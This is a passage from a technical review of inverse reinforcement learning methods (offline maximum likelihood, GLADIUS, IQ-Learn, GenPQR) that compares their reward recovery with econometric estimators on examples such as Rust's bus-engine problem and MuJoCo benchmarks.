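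The main statistical result is that the gap between the likelihood the analyst wants and the one the algorithm can compute depends on the world model's error, averaged over the states and actions the expert visits. The logged data therefore needs to cover only those states and actions, which reduces the data required when the expert keeps to a small part of the state space. The required number of transitions still grows steeply with the discount factor β. By the stated formula, raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about 12,000. The result also relies on counting visits to each state and action, so it applies to finite state spaces and not to the continuous robot states in the experiments.

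As in the online papers, the guarantees bound a gap in likelihood. The recovered policy is close to the expert's if rewards are linear, coverage is sufficient, and the expert's policy is optimal in the penalized world model for some reward. No theorem bounds the distance between the recovered reward and the true one.

#### What pessimism does to the reward

The penalty complicates structural estimation because the model must now explain the expert's choices as those of an agent who receives the reward minus the penalty. The likelihood depends only on this difference, so a flexible reward network can cancel the penalty wherever the expert ignores it.

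Suppose that in the two-state example, with the reward for waiting fixed at zero and a perfect world model, the log has few examples of acting in B, so the method subtracts a penalty of 1 from the agent's reward for doing it. The fitted reward for acting in B rises from −5.62 to −4.62 to offset the penalty. If the analyst later uses that reward without the penalty, the predicted agent acts 34% of the time in B instead of the real agent's 20%, and 57% of the time in A instead of 50%.

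An economist would also object to the premise. Zurcher knew how buses aged, even if an analyst has few records of engines beyond 350,000 miles. A model that makes him dislike such engines because the analyst's data are sparse misdescribes his preferences. Pessimism makes sense for an engineer who will run the resulting policy on a real robot, but much less sense in an account of what the expert wanted.

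#### A slope where there should be none

Errors in the world model make the objective slope along directions in which the true likelihood is flat. The algorithm maximizes the short formula for L, using the expert's trajectories from the real environment in one half and the learned model in the other. The flat directions come from a cancellation that requires the same transition law in both halves.

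Suppose the world model gives a 1% chance that waiting in B moves the agent to A, which never actually happens. The expert's discounted count of waiting in B is 4.93. Raising the potential of B by 1 then adds 0.9 × 4.93 × 0.01 = 0.044 to the objective without changing any choices. Raising it by 100 adds 4.4. Gradient ascent will keep widening the gap in value between the two states until the analyst stops training or the rewards hit a limit. The theorems assume such a limit. The slope is small when the world model is accurate, so the policy may fit well long before the drift is noticeable. The online version has the same weakness whenever a small sample of expert transitions or starting states is unrepresentative.

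An anchor would help here by preventing the reward from shifting along a shaping direction. The tilt would then appear as a bias in the fitted policy, which the analyst could at least detect by comparing predicted with observed choices.

### High returns and accurate rewards

The experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and measure the return, the total true reward that the trained policy earns in an episode. In the online tests with five expert trajectories, the version with action-dependent rewards earned between 86% and 99% of the expert's return on five robots. It outperformed every other method tested, including GAIL and IQ-Learn, on four of them. On the fifth, a humanoid, it earned 5,282, slightly less than the 5,400 earned by f-IRL, which learns a state-only reward by matching the states the expert visits. Behaviour cloning, which learns to predict the expert's action from the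 state, earned less than a fifth of the expert's return on every robot.

The offline tests use logs from D4RL, a public benchmark. "Medium" logs come from a half-trained policy, "medium-replay" logs record everything an agent did while learning, and "medium-expert" logs add a million transitions from an expert-level policy. This table gives average returns with 5,000 expert steps. ValueDICE is an imitation method that learns no explicit reward, and CLARE is another offline inverse reinforcement learning method that uses a world model.

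| Robot | Log | Offline maximum likelihood | Best rival | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Medium | 2,453 | 3,073 (ValueDICE) | 3,512 |
| Hopper | Medium-replay | 3,046 | 3,073 (ValueDICE) | 3,512 |
| Hopper | Medium-expert | 3,347 | 3,350 (CLARE) | 3,512 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium | 7,641 | 4,472 (behaviour cloning) | 12,175 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium-replay | 9,237 | 4,472 (behaviour cloning) | 12,175 |
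| HalfCheetah | Medium-expert | 11,231 | 4,472 (behaviour cloning) | 12,175 |
| Walker2d | Medium | 3,989 | 3,191 (ValueDICE) | 5,384 |
| Walker2d | Medium-replay | 3,995 | 3,191 (ValueDICE) | 5,384 |
| Walker2d | Medium-expert | 4,201 | 3,191 (ValueDICE) | 5,384 |

The method wins six of the nine comparisons, most of them by a wide margin. Zeng and colleagues describe the gap as small where it loses. That is true of two Hopper logs, but on the medium Hopper log it trails by 20%, and by 29% with 10,000 expert steps. The strongest results are on HalfCheetah with a single expert trajectory of 1,000 steps, where its return is 10,812 with the medium-expert log, against 2,799 for behaviour cloning.

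Some of this advantage comes from the data. Behaviour cloning and ValueDICE were trained only on the expert trajectories, while the maximum-likelihood method also used the large log. CLARE used the log too but did badly on HalfCheetah. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to CLARE's objective, which pulls the policy towards everything in the log, good or bad.

None of these numbers measures the reward, since every member of the shaped family leads to the same policy and so the same return. The offline paper does test reward transfer. It uses the reward learned with the medium-expert log to label the transitions in the medium-replay log, then trains a new policy on the labelled data. Performance is about as good as when the method learns from the medium-replay log directly. But the robot and its physics are the same in both logs, so a wrongly shaped reward would pass this test as easily as the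 true one.

In *Structural Estimation*, Zeng and colleagues run a better test by changing the physics. They repeat Fu and colleagues' experiment with the simulated ant, learning a reward from one trajectory of a healthy ant and then training a disabled one on it. Their maximum-likelihood reward scores 187.7, which is 59% of the true reward's 320.2, against 156.5 for f-IRL and −1.0 for IQ-Learn. AIRL's entry is 130.3, the same figure that Fu and colleagues had published, so it was probably copied and not obtained from the same single trajectory. The maximum-likelihood reward in this test depends only on the state, which is the restriction AIRL imposes, so the result doesn't show how well the action-dependent version would transfer, with or without an anchor.

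### The comparison with two-step estimation

Kang considers the offline method a neural version of Hotz and Miller's two-step estimator with a penalty added, and concludes that it inherits the estimator's strengths and weaknesses "essentially unchanged". This is right about the transition law, since both methods have to estimate it and both perform worse when it has many dimensions, but the rest of the comparison is less accurate.

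Zeng and colleagues' method is closer to Rust's procedure with an unfinished inner loop. Unlike the two-step method, it never estimates the choice probabilities separately. Kang also describes the inner loop as a full solution. The published algorithm was designed to avoid one, although in practice it runs 20 simulated episodes of policy training between reward updates. Kang's account also includes a guarantee on the squared error of the reward, but the offline paper's theorems contain no such guarantee. Without a normalization none could hold, because rewards as different as the two columns above have the same likelihood.

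Sanghvi and colleagues compared full solutions with two-step estimates and found that the distinction matters most when data are scarce. They also included a repeated version of the two-step method, which uses the fitted policy as the new estimate of the choice probabilities. EPIC, one of their measures of reward quality, treats shaped versions of a reward as identical, so it tests only the part of the reward that can be inferred from choices.

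In a grid world whose reward depended on three features (path, obstacle and goal), the full solution did well with few trajectories, and both approximate methods did poorly. The full solution can estimate the expert's aversion to all obstacles from a handful of detours, but the two-step method needs good choice probabilities even in states the expert rarely visited. In a task in which a car must climb a hill, each of the 10,000 states had its own feature, so data from one state gave no information about the reward in another. Every method did poorly until it had about 400 trajectories. In a third environment, with neural-network rewards, the approaches showed no difference in performance at any amount of data. In all three settings, the methods converged to similar results as data accumulated, and the approximate ones were far faster.

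| Training time in seconds | Full solution | Repeated two-step | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing car, 10,000 states | 4,196 | 589 | 194 |
| Coloured-object grid, 256 states | 32 | 4 | 2 |
| Coloured-object grid, 4,096 states | 10,699 | 341 | 104 |

Of the two families, likelihood maximization performs better with scarce data in some settings but takes more computing time, although the single loop reduces that time. These experiments used small, discrete environments, and Sanghvi and colleagues either took the transition law as known or estimated it beforehand. The experiments therefore do not show how a poor world model affects either family.

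Errors in the world model distort the recovered reward even when the fit to behaviour is perfect. Suppose that in the two-state example, the analyst fixes the reward for waiting at zero and knows every choice probability exactly, but the world model wrongly includes a one-in-ten chance that acting in A fails to move the agent. The recovered reward for acting in A falls from 4.23 to 3.81, and comparing predicted with observed choices would not reveal the mistake.

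## GLADIUS: one training loss for choices and the anchor equation

GLADIUS (Gradient-based Learning with Ascent-Descent for Inverse Utility learning from Samples) recovers an anchored reward without estimating the transition law. Kang and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 and revised the paper in June 2026.

Deep PQR already worked without a transition model, but it runs in stages and estimates the anchor's Q-function by repeated fitting. Kang and colleagues object that such fitting can diverge, even with unlimited data and a linear function with one parameter. GLADIUS instead trains one Q-network by gradient steps on a single loss, and the Q-function the analyst wants minimizes that loss.

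### Two terms for one Q-function

For each record of a state s and an action a, the loss is

−log π_Q(a|s) + 1[a = anchor] × (g(s) + β E[V_Q(s′) | s,anchor] − Q(s,anchor))².

Here π_Q and V_Q are the policy and soft value implied by the candidate Q, and 1[a = anchor] equals one when the agent took the anchor action and zero otherwise. The likelihood term, on the left, measures how badly Q predicts the observed choice. The anchor term, on the right, is the squared Bellman error, which measures how far Q is from satisfying the soft Bellman equation. It applies only to the anchor action because the analyst knows only that action's reward. The loss contains no unknown rewards, so GLADIUS, unlike Rust's algorithm, never has to solve a decision problem for a trial reward.

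Neither the likelihood term nor the anchor term determines the Q-values alone. In the two-state example, the agent waits half the time in A and 80% of the time in B, and waiting gives zero reward and leaves the state unchanged. The likelihood term fixes only the difference between the Q-values for waiting and acting, which is zero in A and 1.39 in B. Adding 100 to both Q-values in A would not affect it. The anchor term requires the Q-value for waiting in A to be 0.9 times V(A). Q-values of 1.00 for waiting and −1.14 for acting meet that requirement, but they imply that the agent waits 89% of the time in A. Only a Q-value of 6.24 for both actions in A satisfies both terms.

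With unlimited data, the loss has a unique minimizer on the states the expert visits. The true Q-function minimizes both terms, so any other minimizer of their sum must also minimize both. It must therefore match the choice probabilities and satisfy the anchor equation, and by the contraction argument from the bus-engine section, only one function does both. The argument doesn't depend on unvisited states, because under the logit rule the expert takes the anchor action with positive probability in every state it visits, and so also visits every state that action can lead to.

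Any positive weight on the anchor term would give the same minimizer with unlimited data. With limited data, the weight affects the result because the two terms have different units and reducing one can increase the other. Kang and colleagues weight them equally.

When the discount factor β is close to one, the anchor term only loosely determines the overall level of Q. Rawat and Rust point out that adding a constant C to every value changes the Bellman error by only (1 − β)C. At β = 0.95, a Q-function that is too high by 10 everywhere predicts the same choices as the correct one and has a squared anchor error of only 0.25. The error in each reward is also small, at 0.5.

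### The trouble with squaring a single sample

The anchor term contains an average over next states, and the analyst doesn't know the transition law. Each record shows one next state. The obvious shortcut is to use V of that state in place of the average, but squaring then causes a bias:

average of (one-sample error)² = (Bellman error)² + β² × variance of V(s′).

The variance doesn't shrink as the log grows, because every record still has only one next state. A fixed variance would be harmless, but this one depends on V, which comes from the network being trained. The optimizer can therefore lower the loss by making the values of different next states more alike.

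In a variant of the two-state example, waiting in either state leads to A or B with equal probability. Acting still moves the agent to the other state, the choice probabilities are unchanged, and β is 0.9. The log contains as many waits in A as in B, and the choice probabilities are fixed at their true values. The table compares the true solution with the one that minimizes the one-sample loss on unlimited data.

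| | True solution | Minimum of the one-sample loss |
|---|---|---|
| V(A) | 4.82 | 4.71 |
| V(B) | 4.35 | 4.45 |
| Reward for waiting in A | 0 | −0.11 |
| Reward for waiting in B | 0 | 0.11 |
| Reward for acting in A | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Reward for acting in B | −1.60 | −1.40 |
| Average squared one-sample error | 0.045 | 0.025 |

A wrong solution has a lower training loss than the true one. The wrong solution shrinks the gap between V(A) and V(B) by 45% and violates the anchor by assigning a nonzero reward to waiting in both states.

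Reinforcement learning researchers call this the *double-sampling problem*, because two independent samples of the next state for the same state and action would solve it. Deep PQR avoids it by holding the target values fixed during each round of fitting, so the noise in them averages out.

### A second network for the average

GLADIUS corrects the bias with another network, ζ(s,a), which learns the average of V(s′) for each state and action, like the last network in Deep PQR. Its remaining squared error is the variance. The corrected anchor term for one record is

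(g(s) + β V(s′) − Q(s,anchor))² − β² (V(s′) − ζ(s,anchor))².

If we multiply out the two squares, β²V(s′)² appears in both and cancels. The remaining expression is linear in V(s′), so a single sample gives an unbiased estimate of it. In the example, ζ is 4.58 in both states, the true solution's corrected loss is zero on average, and the flattened solution no longer has a lower loss.

Each round of training has two steps:

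1. Hold Q fixed and move ζ one gradient step towards predicting V(s′), using records of every action.
2. Hold ζ fixed and move Q one gradient step down the likelihood loss plus the corrected anchor loss.

At the end, the analyst computes the reward of every action as

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β ζ(s,a).

The same network thus removes the bias and supplies the discounted future value that must be subtracted from Q. Because of the second role, it is trained on records of all actions, although the bias correction needs only records of the anchor action. If transitions are deterministic, the variance is zero, and the analyst can drop the network and use V of the observed next state.

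ζ predicts one number, whereas a transition model has to predict the whole next state, which may have a hundred interdependent variables. But ζ's number is specific to the environment that produced the log. Kang and colleagues suggest that if only rewards change, an analyst can relabel the log with the new rewards and train a policy on it offline. If the transition law changes, the analyst still has to model the new law.

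The correction works only if ζ is close to the true average. When ζ is off by e, the corrected loss is too low by β²e² on average, so the Q-network can reduce its loss by shifting values faster than ζ can follow. The correction also fails if ζ memorizes the exact V(s′) of every record, because the subtracted square is then zero and the biased loss returns.

### The convergence theorem and its conditions

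The loss is not convex in the weights of a neural network, so gradient descent could in principle stop at a poor solution. Kang and colleagues rule this out with the *Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality*, which requires a constant c > 0 such that

½ ‖gradient‖² ≥ c × (loss − minimum loss).

The slope is then bounded away from zero wherever the loss is above its minimum, so descent can't get stuck. The combined loss has this property, though sums of two functions with it don't always have it, because the two gradients can't cancel completely. The likelihood gradient changes only the differences between actions within a state, while the anchor gradient always has a part that changes their common level.

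Kang and colleagues use this to derive convergence to the global minimum. The root-mean-square error in Q, taken over the states and actions in the expert's behaviour, has a part that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of records. The part due to unfinished training shrinks at best as one over the fourth root of the number of training steps, so halving it takes at least sixteen times as many steps.

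The theorem assumes *realizability*, meaning that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the true Q-function exactly. A large network can come close to this if the function is smooth. The result applies only to states the expert visits, and even in those states, there are few records for fitting the anchor term if the expert rarely chooses the anchor action.

The most demanding condition is that, throughout training, small changes in the network's weights can move its outputs at all the data points independently of one another. Kang and colleagues show that sufficiently wide networks meet this condition with high probability. Kang adds in the lecture note that training must then stay in the "lazy" regime, where the weights remain so close to their random starting values that the network behaves almost like a linear model. When networks learn useful features of images or text, their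 weights generally move further.

This condition also undermines the correction. If ζ can adjust its output at every data point independently, its training loss is stationary only at the best possible fit to the data. When states recur, this is harmless, because the best fit to many records of the same state and action is their average. But when every state is unique, as with continuous variables, each state and action has only one recorded next state, and ζ memorizes it. The method then minimizes the biased loss in the very setting where the optimization theorem applies most cleanly. Small networks or early stopping may prevent this, but then the theorem's conditions no longer hold.

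The constant c is also small in the cases that matter. For the anchor term, c contains the factor (1 − β)², which is small when β is near 1. When no state recurs, c shrinks at least roughly as fast as the inverse square of the number of records. The stated rate is therefore little help in deciding how long to train on a large dataset.

### Simulated buses

Kang and colleagues tested reward recovery on a simplified version of Rust's bus problem. Mileage runs from 1 to 20. Keeping the engine costs as much as the current mileage, and the mileage then rises by 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. Replacing the engine costs 5 and resets the mileage to 1. The discount factor is 0.95, and each simulated bus runs for 100 periods. They trained on 80% of the buses and evaluated on the rest.

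The measure is the mean absolute percentage error of the recovered reward over the states and actions in the evaluation data. SAmQ, which Geng and colleagues published in 2023, groups similar states. Behaviour cloning fits Q with the likelihood term alone.

| Buses | Rust | Maximum likelihood | GLADIUS | SAmQ | IQ-Learn | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62% | 3.62% | 3.44% | 4.92% | 114% | 81% |
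| 250 | 1.37% | 1.10% | 0.84% | 3.65% | 113% | 72% |
| 500 | 0.90% | 0.84% | 0.55% | 3.13% | 113% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 0.71% | 0.64% | 0.52% | 1.55% | 113% | 72% |
| 2,500 | 0.68% | 0.62% | 0.13% | – | 112% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 0.40% | 0.43% | 0.12% | – | 119% | 46% |

SAmQ ran out of memory at 2,500 buses. The maximum-likelihood column shows Zeng and colleagues' offline method, using the correct linear cost formula and the true transition law instead of a neural reward and a world model. These changes make it nearly the same estimator as Rust's, which was also given the correct formula and transition law, so the two columns are close.

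It is surprising that GLADIUS beat them, because its Q-network had two hidden layers of ten units and was given neither the cost formula nor the transition law. Kang and colleagues attribute the result to the uneven data. Buses spend most of their time at low mileage, where GLADIUS is accurate, so its errors at high mileage carry little weight in the evaluation.

#### Which payoff was known

A simpler explanation is that GLADIUS was given one of the two costs. The description of the experiment doesn't name the anchor, but Kang's lecture note names replacement as the anchor in the bus problem, and the detailed results fit that. With only 50 buses, GLADIUS estimates the reward of replacement at between −4.999 and −5.002 at every mileage from 1 to 10, including mileages with one or two recorded replacements, so the analyst must have supplied the true payoff of −5. Rust's estimator had to infer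 the replacement cost from the choices and estimated it at 4.81.

Replacements make up over 40% of the evaluation data. Kang and colleagues list the estimates and frequencies for one run with 50 buses and one with 1,000, which is enough to calculate the errors for each action separately.

| Buses | Action | GLADIUS | Rust | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Keep | 6.2% | 3.5% | 4.1% |
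| 50 | Replace | 0.02% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | Keep | 0.5% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | Replace | 0.05% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

In the smaller run, the classical estimators recover the unknown part of the reward better, and GLADIUS has a lower average error only because of the payoff it was given. In the larger run, GLADIUS also estimates the cost of keeping the engine more accurately, but the comparison is still uneven. In all four classical fits, the replacement cost and the slope of the maintenance cost are wrong in the same direction and by nearly the same percentage, so fixing the replacement cost at its true value would probably have removed most of the error in the slope too. A fair test would give every estimator the same known payoff.

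The classical methods are clearly better at high mileage. At a mileage of 10, where keeping the engine costs 10, GLADIUS estimates 13.68 from 50 buses and 9.36 from 1,000, while Rust's estimator gives 9.65 and 10.12. Neither evaluation set includes a bus kept at that mileage. Rust's estimator can extrapolate using the correct linear formula, but the network in GLADIUS has no such formula to constrain its estimates. An economist needs these high-mileage estimates to predict what happens when engines become more expensive, because the manager would then keep old engines for longer.

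The basic bus test also provides no evidence about the double-sampling correction. Replacement always resets the mileage to 1, so the next state after the anchor action is certain and the variance is zero. The one-sample anchor loss would therefore have been unbiased without the averaging network, although the network is still needed for the reward of keeping the engine, where transitions are random.

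#### From a reward map to a cost formula

An economist may want a replacement cost and a maintenance slope from GLADIUS rather than a table of rewards. These can't be read from the network's weights, because many different weights produce the same rewards. EconIRL's *Reward Projection and Feature Rank* recommends treating the anchored rewards as the result, then fitting a formula to the differences between each action's reward and the anchor's. The formula's parameters are unique only if the features differ between actions in enough independent ways. A feature with the same value for every action, such as the age of the bus, cancels out of the differences, so its coefficient can't be determined.

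For the buses, the reward for keeping the engine minus the reward for replacing it should equal the replacement cost minus the slope times the mileage. If the estimated rewards are exact, two mileages are enough to determine both parameters. Otherwise, the answer depends on how the analyst weights the mileages. In the run with 50 buses, fitting a line to GLADIUS's estimates for mileages 1 to 10 with equal weights gives a slope of 1.42 and a replacement cost of 6.23. Weighting each mileage by how often the manager kept the engine there reduces the influence of mileages where the network had little data, and gives 0.99 and 4.93, close to the true values of 1 and 5.

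### A hundred irrelevant variables

Kang and colleagues then added up to 100 extra state variables, each redrawn at random every period from the integers between −10 and 10. These variables affect neither the rewards nor the mileage, but the methods have to learn this from the data. With 100 of them there are more than 10¹³⁰ possible states, far too many for Rust's algorithm in its usual form. Every test used 1,000 buses.

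| Extra variables | GLADIUS | SAmQ | IQ-Learn | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.24% | 1.79% | 112% | 151% |
| 5 | 2.51% | 2.77% | 192% | 171% |
| 20 | 6.07% | – | 180% | 180% |
| 50 | 9.76% | – | 282% | 205% |
| 100 | 11.35% | – | 321% | 289% |

The strongest evidence for GLADIUS is that its error rises only to about 11% even as the number of states becomes enormous. SAmQ matches GLADIUS, within the reported standard errors, with up to five extra variables, but has no results for more than five.

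The average again includes replacements. If GLADIUS recovered their known payoff almost exactly, as it did without the extra variables, an overall error of 11% would mean an error of about 20% on the cost of keeping the engine. The extra variables are also easy to handle because they carry no information. An analyst who noticed that they don't predict choices could drop them and go back to Rust's estimator, with an error below 1%. Harder cases would have many variables that each matter a little, or that affect how the state changes.

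These networks also fall far short of the convergence theorem's conditions. The Q-network has 101 inputs and two layers of ten units, or roughly 1,150 weights. The training data contain 80,000 records, nearly all from different states, so the theorem would require the network to adjust about 160,000 outputs independently. It has too few weights to do this, but it still works reasonably well. Its small size may even help by making memorization impossible.

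### IQ-Learn: a reward chosen by a penalty

IQ-Learn also trains a Q-network directly and calculates the reward from it, as r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β E[V_Q(s′) | s,a]. It has no anchor. It maximizes

E[r_Q(s,a)] − (1 − β) E[V_Q(s₀)] − λ E[ψ(r_Q(s,a))],

where s₀ is the initial state, the other averages run over the expert's discounted behaviour, and ψ is a penalty on large rewards, in the simplest version ψ(x) = x²/4.

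Kang shows that the part without the penalty equals the average log-likelihood of the expert's choices. Like the offline likelihood, it is the same for every shaped version of a reward, so the penalty alone determines which version is recovered. With a very small λ, the result is the version with the smallest average squared reward over the expert's data. In the original two-state example, the result depends on where the records start.

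| State and action | Waiting fixed at zero | IQ-Learn, records start in A | IQ-Learn, records start in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, wait | 0 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| A, act | 4.23 | −0.40 | −0.65 |
| B, wait | 0 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| B, act | −5.62 | −0.72 | −0.61 |

All three columns imply the same choices. The agent's tastes do not depend on whether the log begins in A or B, but the penalty produces different rewards because the starting state changes how often each action appears in the average. A larger λ would also pull the policy away from the observed choices.

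Kang and colleagues' paper gives another reason for IQ-Learn's poor results, that its Q-function may violate the Bellman equation. Kang's lecture note is more convincing on this point. IQ-Learn defines its reward so that the Bellman equation holds for any Q, so the equation holds even though the reward is wrong.

More data can't correct this. IQ-Learn's error in the basic bus test was 114% with 50 buses and 119% with 5,000, while guessing zero for every reward would give an error of 100%. But the measure is very sensitive to the overall level of the reward. If the analyst had set the payoff of replacement to the conventional zero, all of GLADIUS's rewards would have been 5 too high. They would imply the same choices, but the error would be about 275%, given the mix of states in the run with 1,000 buses. Most of the gap between GLADIUS and IQ-Learn in these tables may therefore come from the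 replacement payoff of −5, which only GLADIUS was given.

The missing anchor does no harm to imitation. Kang and colleagues compared the methods on three standard control tasks, using 1 to 15 expert trajectories. On Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, all three methods scored 100% of the expert's return every time. Behaviour cloning did best on Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, and on Lunar Lander with seven or more trajectories. GLADIUS was ahead on Lunar Lander with one and three trajectories, contrary to the paper's claim that behaviour cloning consistently does best. However, the differences are small compared with the variation between episodes.

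An analyst could also anchor IQ-Learn or behaviour cloning after training, by solving for the potential that gives replacement its known payoff, as in the correction to Deep PQR's comparison. The bus tests include neither these anchored versions nor Deep PQR, so they do not show whether training on the two terms together recovers the reward better than fitting the choices first and then applying the same anchor.

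## Fixing an average reward instead of one action's reward

Some problems have no action whose reward the analyst could plausibly know in every state. A doctor who adjusts a dose every week never does nothing, and if doses vary continuously, no single dose appears often enough in the records to serve as an anchor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* offers a more general rule for such cases. The analyst chooses weights μ(a|s) that add up to one in each state and assumes that the weighted average reward is known:

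Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s).

Fixing the weighted average reward at g(s) supplies one number per state, which is what the observed choices leave undetermined. Putting all the weight on one action gives the familiar anchor. That action can differ between states. For a phone customer, the natural reference is staying on the current plan, whichever plan that is. Equal weights with g = 0 give the *sum-to-zero* rule, under which the rewards in each state add up to zero across actions. If the weights equal the agent's choice probabilities, g(s) is the average reward that people in state s receive, which one might estimate from separate outcome data.

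### Solving for the reward

Every reward that explains the choices has the form log π(a|s) + V(s) − β E[V(s′) | s,a]. Averaging this expression with the weights μ and setting the result equal to g(s) gives

V(s) = g(s) − Σₐ μ(a|s) log π(a|s) + β Σₐ μ(a|s) E[V(s′) | s,a].

This is the anchor equation with an average in place of the single action. It also has exactly one bounded solution. V(s) is now a discounted sum along the path of an imaginary agent that picks actions with probabilities μ, the reference policy.

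In the two-state example (waiting 50% of the time in A and 80% in B, with β at 0.9), equal weights and g = 0 give

V(A) = 0.693 + 0.45 V(A) + 0.45 V(B)

V(B) = 0.916 + 0.45 V(A) + 0.45 V(B),

so V(A) = 7.936 and V(B) = 8.159. The rewards for acting are then

r(A,act) = −0.693 + 7.936 − 0.9 × 8.159 = −0.10

r(B,act) = −1.609 + 8.159 − 0.9 × 7.936 = −0.59.

The last column below sets the average to zero with the agent's own choice probabilities as weights.

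| State and action | Waiting fixed at zero | Equal weights | Agent's own choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, wait | 0 | 0.10 | −0.12 |
| A, act | 4.23 | −0.10 | 0.12 |
| B, wait | 0 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| B, act | −5.62 | −0.59 | −1.30 |

All three rewards produce exactly the observed choices, but they differ in whether acting in A is rewarding and even in which state is better. With waiting fixed at zero, A is worth 4.70 more than B, but under the sum-to-zero rule B is worth 0.22 more than A.

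### The algorithm

The method, GenPQR (Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward), needs a classifier and a regression routine, both of which can be standard software. The notation m(s,a) stands for the current estimate of the continuation value E[V(s′) | s,a].

1. Train the classifier to predict the action from the state, and take the logs of its probabilities.
2. Set m to zero everywhere.
3. For each record, compute the value of the observed next state as the μ-weighted average of g(s′) − log π(a′|s′) + β m(s′,a′) over the actions a′ available there.
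4. Fit a regression that predicts these values from s and a. Use it as the new m, and return to step 3 until the estimates settle.
5. Compute V(s) for the present state with the formula in step 3, and the reward as log π(a|s) + V(s) − β m(s,a).

The paper's main algorithm fits the regressions to log π(a|s) − g(s) − β m(s,a), which it treats as a Q-function. An appendix gives the equivalent version in terms of m. For continuous actions, a probability density estimate replaces the classifier, and integrals replace the sums.

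The weights affect how many rounds the regressions need. In the two-state example, the sum-to-zero rule gives the final rewards after one round. Under equal weights, the reference policy is equally likely to be in A or B next period wherever it starts, so later rounds raise both values by the same amount, which cancels out of the reward. With waiting as the anchor, the estimate for acting in A would be only 2.41 after eight rounds and would eventually converge to 4.23.

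GenPQR also makes better use of the data than Deep PQR, because it trains one network on every transition, not just those that follow the anchor action. The extra transitions help because training on one action can improve the network's estimates for another. With a table that had a separate entry for each state and action instead of a network, the anchor's entries would depend only on the anchor's transitions, and the two methods would give the same answer.

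### Tests against Deep PQR and other methods

This table adds GenPQR's results to the Deep PQR errors given earlier for simulations with deterministic transitions. Both methods start from the same AIRL estimate of the policy, and both use the fact that action 0 has zero reward. The errors are mean squared errors, averaged over 100 runs.

| Anchor transitions | Deep PQR | GenPQR |
|---|---|---|
| 311 | 2.60 | 0.91 |
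| 1,559 | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 6,280 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR has a large advantage when the anchor is rare and almost none when the anchor is common. Both methods used the same single anchor, so these results are not evidence for or against averaging.

Another test used 1,000 trajectories and a common anchor, and varied the components.

| Method | Policy estimate | Reward error | Correlation with true reward | Seconds |
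|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenPQR, neural network | Classifier | 0.37 | 0.81 | 5 |
| GenPQR, neural network | AIRL | 0.63 | 0.72 | 26 |
| Deep PQR | AIRL | 0.79 | 0.69 | 38 |
| GenPQR, boosted trees | Classifier | 1.07 | 0.49 | 2 |
| GenPQR, boosted trees | AIRL | 1.07 | 0.41 | 24 |
| MaxEnt-IRL | Its own | 1.17 | 0.35 | 9 |
| AIRL's own reward | AIRL | 2.17 | −0.01 | 24 |
| Log of the policy | AIRL | 3.40 | 0.37 | 24 |

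The plain classifier predicted held-out choices better than AIRL did, and it led to a better reward in a fifth of the time. That is a strong argument against adversarial training when the analyst only needs choice probabilities. The five rows that use AIRL's policy have errors from 0.63 to 3.40, although the policy fits the choices equally well in all of them.

The paper concludes that GenPQR "remains effective across estimator choices", but this somewhat overstates the results for boosted trees, which did worse than Deep PQR. The trees may have stopped too early, since they ran for four rounds, which can leave 66% of the initial gap at a discount factor of 0.9.

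#### Learning the average from outcome data

Only one experiment used an average over several actions instead of a single anchor action. It had 20 actions, 2,500 trajectories of choices without rewards, and a separate sample of states and outcomes without actions. Agents with the same rewards and policy generated both samples, so the average outcome in a state estimated g(s) with each action weighted by its choice probability.

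| Information about the reward level | Reward error |
|---|---|
| True anchor payoff, Deep PQR | 2.25 |
| True anchor payoff, GenPQR | 0.44 |
| 100 outcome trajectories, GenPQR | 0.45 |
| 1,000 outcome trajectories, GenPQR | 0.23 |
| 5,000 outcome trajectories, GenPQR | 0.21 |
| True averages and true policy, GenPQR | 0.10 |

A hundred outcome trajectories, with ten outcomes each, were about as useful as knowing the anchor's payoff exactly, and larger samples halved the error. This is the most attractive use of the general rule because it replaces an assumption with a measurement, but the outcomes must be measured in the same units as the reward. A patient's blood pressure, for example, doesn't measure what the doctor was trying to achieve. In the economists' model, even a perfect satisfaction survey would make the estimate of g(s) too high by the entropy of the choice, because satisfaction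 would include the taste shocks that come with the chosen actions.

### What spreading the weight does to errors

In the most harmful mistake from the Deep PQR section, the analyst estimates the frequency of waiting at half its true value in A and correctly in B.

| Rule | r(A,act), correct → mistaken | r(B,act), correct → mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting fixed at zero | 4.23 → 11.57 | −5.62 → −11.85 |
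| Equal weights, average fixed at zero | −0.10 → 0.51 | −0.59 → −0.66 |

The sum-to-zero rule is far less sensitive to the mistake, mostly because its reference policy moves around and soon leaves A, whereas an agent that waits forever in A is affected by the same error every period. Averaging has little to do with this. Fixing the reward for acting at zero, with no averaging, would reduce the sensitivity by a similar amount. The same mistake would then change the recovered rewards for waiting by 0.91 in A and 0.19 in B.

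The error bound for GenPQR depends on the largest ratio of μ(a|s) to π(a|s). An anchor that the agent takes 1% of the time gives a ratio of 100. Equal weights on five actions, the rarest of which has a probability of 1%, give a ratio of 20. Weights equal to the choice probabilities give the smallest possible ratio, 1. The log of a rare action's probability is then weighted only by how often the agent takes that action. Equal weights may not improve on an anchor that the agent takes often if it rarely takes some other action, because they bring the rare action's log probability into the calculation.

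The bound also compares the states that the reference policy would reach with those in the data. For Zurcher's buses, a reference policy with equal weights would replace each engine every other month on average, so the calculation no longer depends on mileages that no bus reached. But at low mileage, half the weight would be on replacing a nearly new engine, which Zurcher never did.

A rare action makes the bound large, whatever the weights. If p is the lowest choice probability, the theorem multiplies the policy error by √2/p², or about 14,000 when p is 1%. This factor is much larger than necessary, since a lemma in the paper's appendix supports √(2/p), or about 14.

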